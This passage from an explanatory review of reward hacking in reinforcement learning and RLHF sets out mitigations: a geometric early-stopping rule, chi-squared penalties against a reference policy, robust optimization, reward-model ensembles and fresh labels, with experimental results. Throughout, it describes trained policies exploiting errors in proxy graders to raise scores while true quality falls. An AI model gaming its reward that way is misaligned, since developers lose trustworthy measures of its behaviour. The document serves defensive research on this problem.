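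The argument is geometric. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, with earlier steps counting for more. This makes each policy a point in a space and each reward function a direction in it, so training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, the true reward rises too. But the set of possible policies has flat walls, and when the policy reaches one, training can only continue along the wall. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

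Let φ be the angle between the policy's current direction of movement and the proxy's direction, and let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the worst case, the true reward points φ + θ away from the movement. It is sure to keep rising only while φ + θ < 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ.

The developer can measure cos φ, because it is the proxy's gain per unit of distance divided by its maximum possible value. If θ is 30°, for example, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below half that maximum.

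Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids with randomly chosen rewards. Ordinary optimization made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The other experiments had no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose potential gains. This fits the caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that stronger optimization doesn't always make a proxy harmful. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule can fail as badly as unrestricted training.

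### Penalizing departures from the reference policy

A developer can also penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, or reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues derive this fix from their definition of reward hacking. They measure the movement with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. This is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the reference policy does it, averaged over the new policy's behavior, minus 1.

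Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

Maximizing this bound means maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where the penalty strength λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), which is zero for a perfect proxy (r = 1). The bound is positive when g/√χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). This is the early-stopping condition, with √χ² as the distance and r as the cosine of the angle.

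The χ² divergence penalizes rare behavior much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier example, where an answer's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in 1,000, the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, but χ² is about a million. If r is 0.6 and ordinary proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. The exploit raises the average proxy reward by only 10, so it no longer produces a net gain.

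For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If proxy scores are normally distributed, the bound then gives the correlation a proxy needs to guarantee that selection does no harm on average.

| Answers drawn | Proxy gain g | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.34 | 0.989 |

Grader A has a correlation of 0.71, so the guarantee covers ten draws but not 100, even though Grader A never does harm. Grader B's correlation is about 0.97 if its top score is 5. The guarantee covers it at 100 draws but not at 1,000, where Grader B does fail.

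### The difficulty of knowing r

The guarantee depends on the true value of r, and an estimate from a sample can be much too high. In about two out of three samples of 400 ordinary answers, Grader B makes no errors. The developer would then measure a correlation of 1 and set the penalty to zero, when the correct strength is about a quarter of the proxy's standard deviation. Rare errors therefore undermine this repair for the same reason they undermine an ordinary validity check.

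Laidlaw and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by trying many penalty strengths and reporting the one with the best true reward, which a developer couldn't observe. With that advantage, the method worked well. In the insulin simulator, the reference policy earned −72.6 (in thousands). The χ² penalty on occupancy measures raised this to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Penalizing changes in the choice of action, as RLHF usually does, gave −74.8. Slightly smaller doses are a minor change at each step, but they add up to dangerous glucose levels. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

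A penalty can block good changes as well as bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested whether any penalty strength would rank a good policy above both the reference policy and a reward-hacking one. In the grid world Rocks & Diamonds, no strength did so in any of ten runs. In three other environments, the share of runs with a workable strength ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the environment, the kind of policy and the divergence.

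Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, developed a more robust version. It trains the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This amounts to maximizing

r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Relative to the proxy gain, the penalty strength is now √(1 − r²)/r. At r = 0.9 this is 0.48, close to the earlier method's 0.44, but at r = 0.3 it is 3.18 instead of 0.95. However, the penalized quantity is smaller, and both bounds become positive at the same point, so the same policies are provably safe under both methods. The robust version chooses among them by their exact worst-case result.

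In tests that included the traffic and insulin simulators, the robust version had better worst-case results than the earlier method, which is unsurprising because it optimizes for the worst case. Its true reward stayed competitive. The robust version also needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin.

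### Ensembles and fresh labels

Larger reward models and more data reduce overoptimization, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that scaling up isn't always feasible. Averaging several reward models can also help with both failures, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If four copies of Grader A had independent noise, averaging their scores would raise the quality of the top-scored answer out of ten from 1.09 to 1.38. With the error correlation implied by Afrin and Shihab's estimate, the quality would rise only to 1.19.

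The measured benefits are similarly modest. On grade-school math problems, Afrin and Shihab found that choosing answers by the average score of five judges yielded a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the result may not carry over to stronger models. Abahana tried a related repair that subtracts a penalty when a reward model is uncertain. The share of comparisons counted as reward hacking fell from 14.5% to about 11%, but the intervals for the reduction included zero.

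Ensembles can also break under optimization pressure. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four different language models. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. An ensemble may delay a breakdown, but it doesn't reveal errors that its members share.

Fresh labels on the policy's own answers can correct such errors because they add information from outside the ensemble. This works only if labelers can still recognize a bad answer after training has made it more convincing. Wolf and colleagues could assume this because a gold model supplied their labels.

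### Whether the difference is only one of degree

The most serious objection to the distinction is that every validity check uses some set of outputs, so a proxy that breaks under optimization is invalid on the outputs that optimization produces. Grader B's errors existed before any selection, and a check on a million ordinary answers would have found about 1,000 of them. Whether they count as weak validity or as a breakdown under pressure then seems to depend on how many answers the developer could check.

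The objection is right for best-of-n, because selection only picks from the same pool, so a large enough sample of ordinary answers would contain every kind of error that selection could pick. The distinction is still useful if the developer states the outputs and the pressure. For example, "Grader B ranks 99.8% of ordinary pairs correctly, but beyond about 700 draws its picks are worse than random ones" is more precise than "Grader B is valid", and it suggests limiting the number of draws instead of replacing the grader. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly says that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that optimization will lead to, as well as on existing labels.

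Training also differs from an ordinary distribution shift in that the new outputs depend on the proxy. If users start asking about a new subject, the developer can label some of the new questions, retrain the reward model and expect the improvement to last. But when a policy has learned to exploit the reward model, retraining removes the errors the policy exploited, and further training then favors outputs that exploit the remaining errors. Another validity check on the latest outputs therefore wouldn't show whether the repair will last, because the outputs will change again once the developer trains on the corrected proxy.
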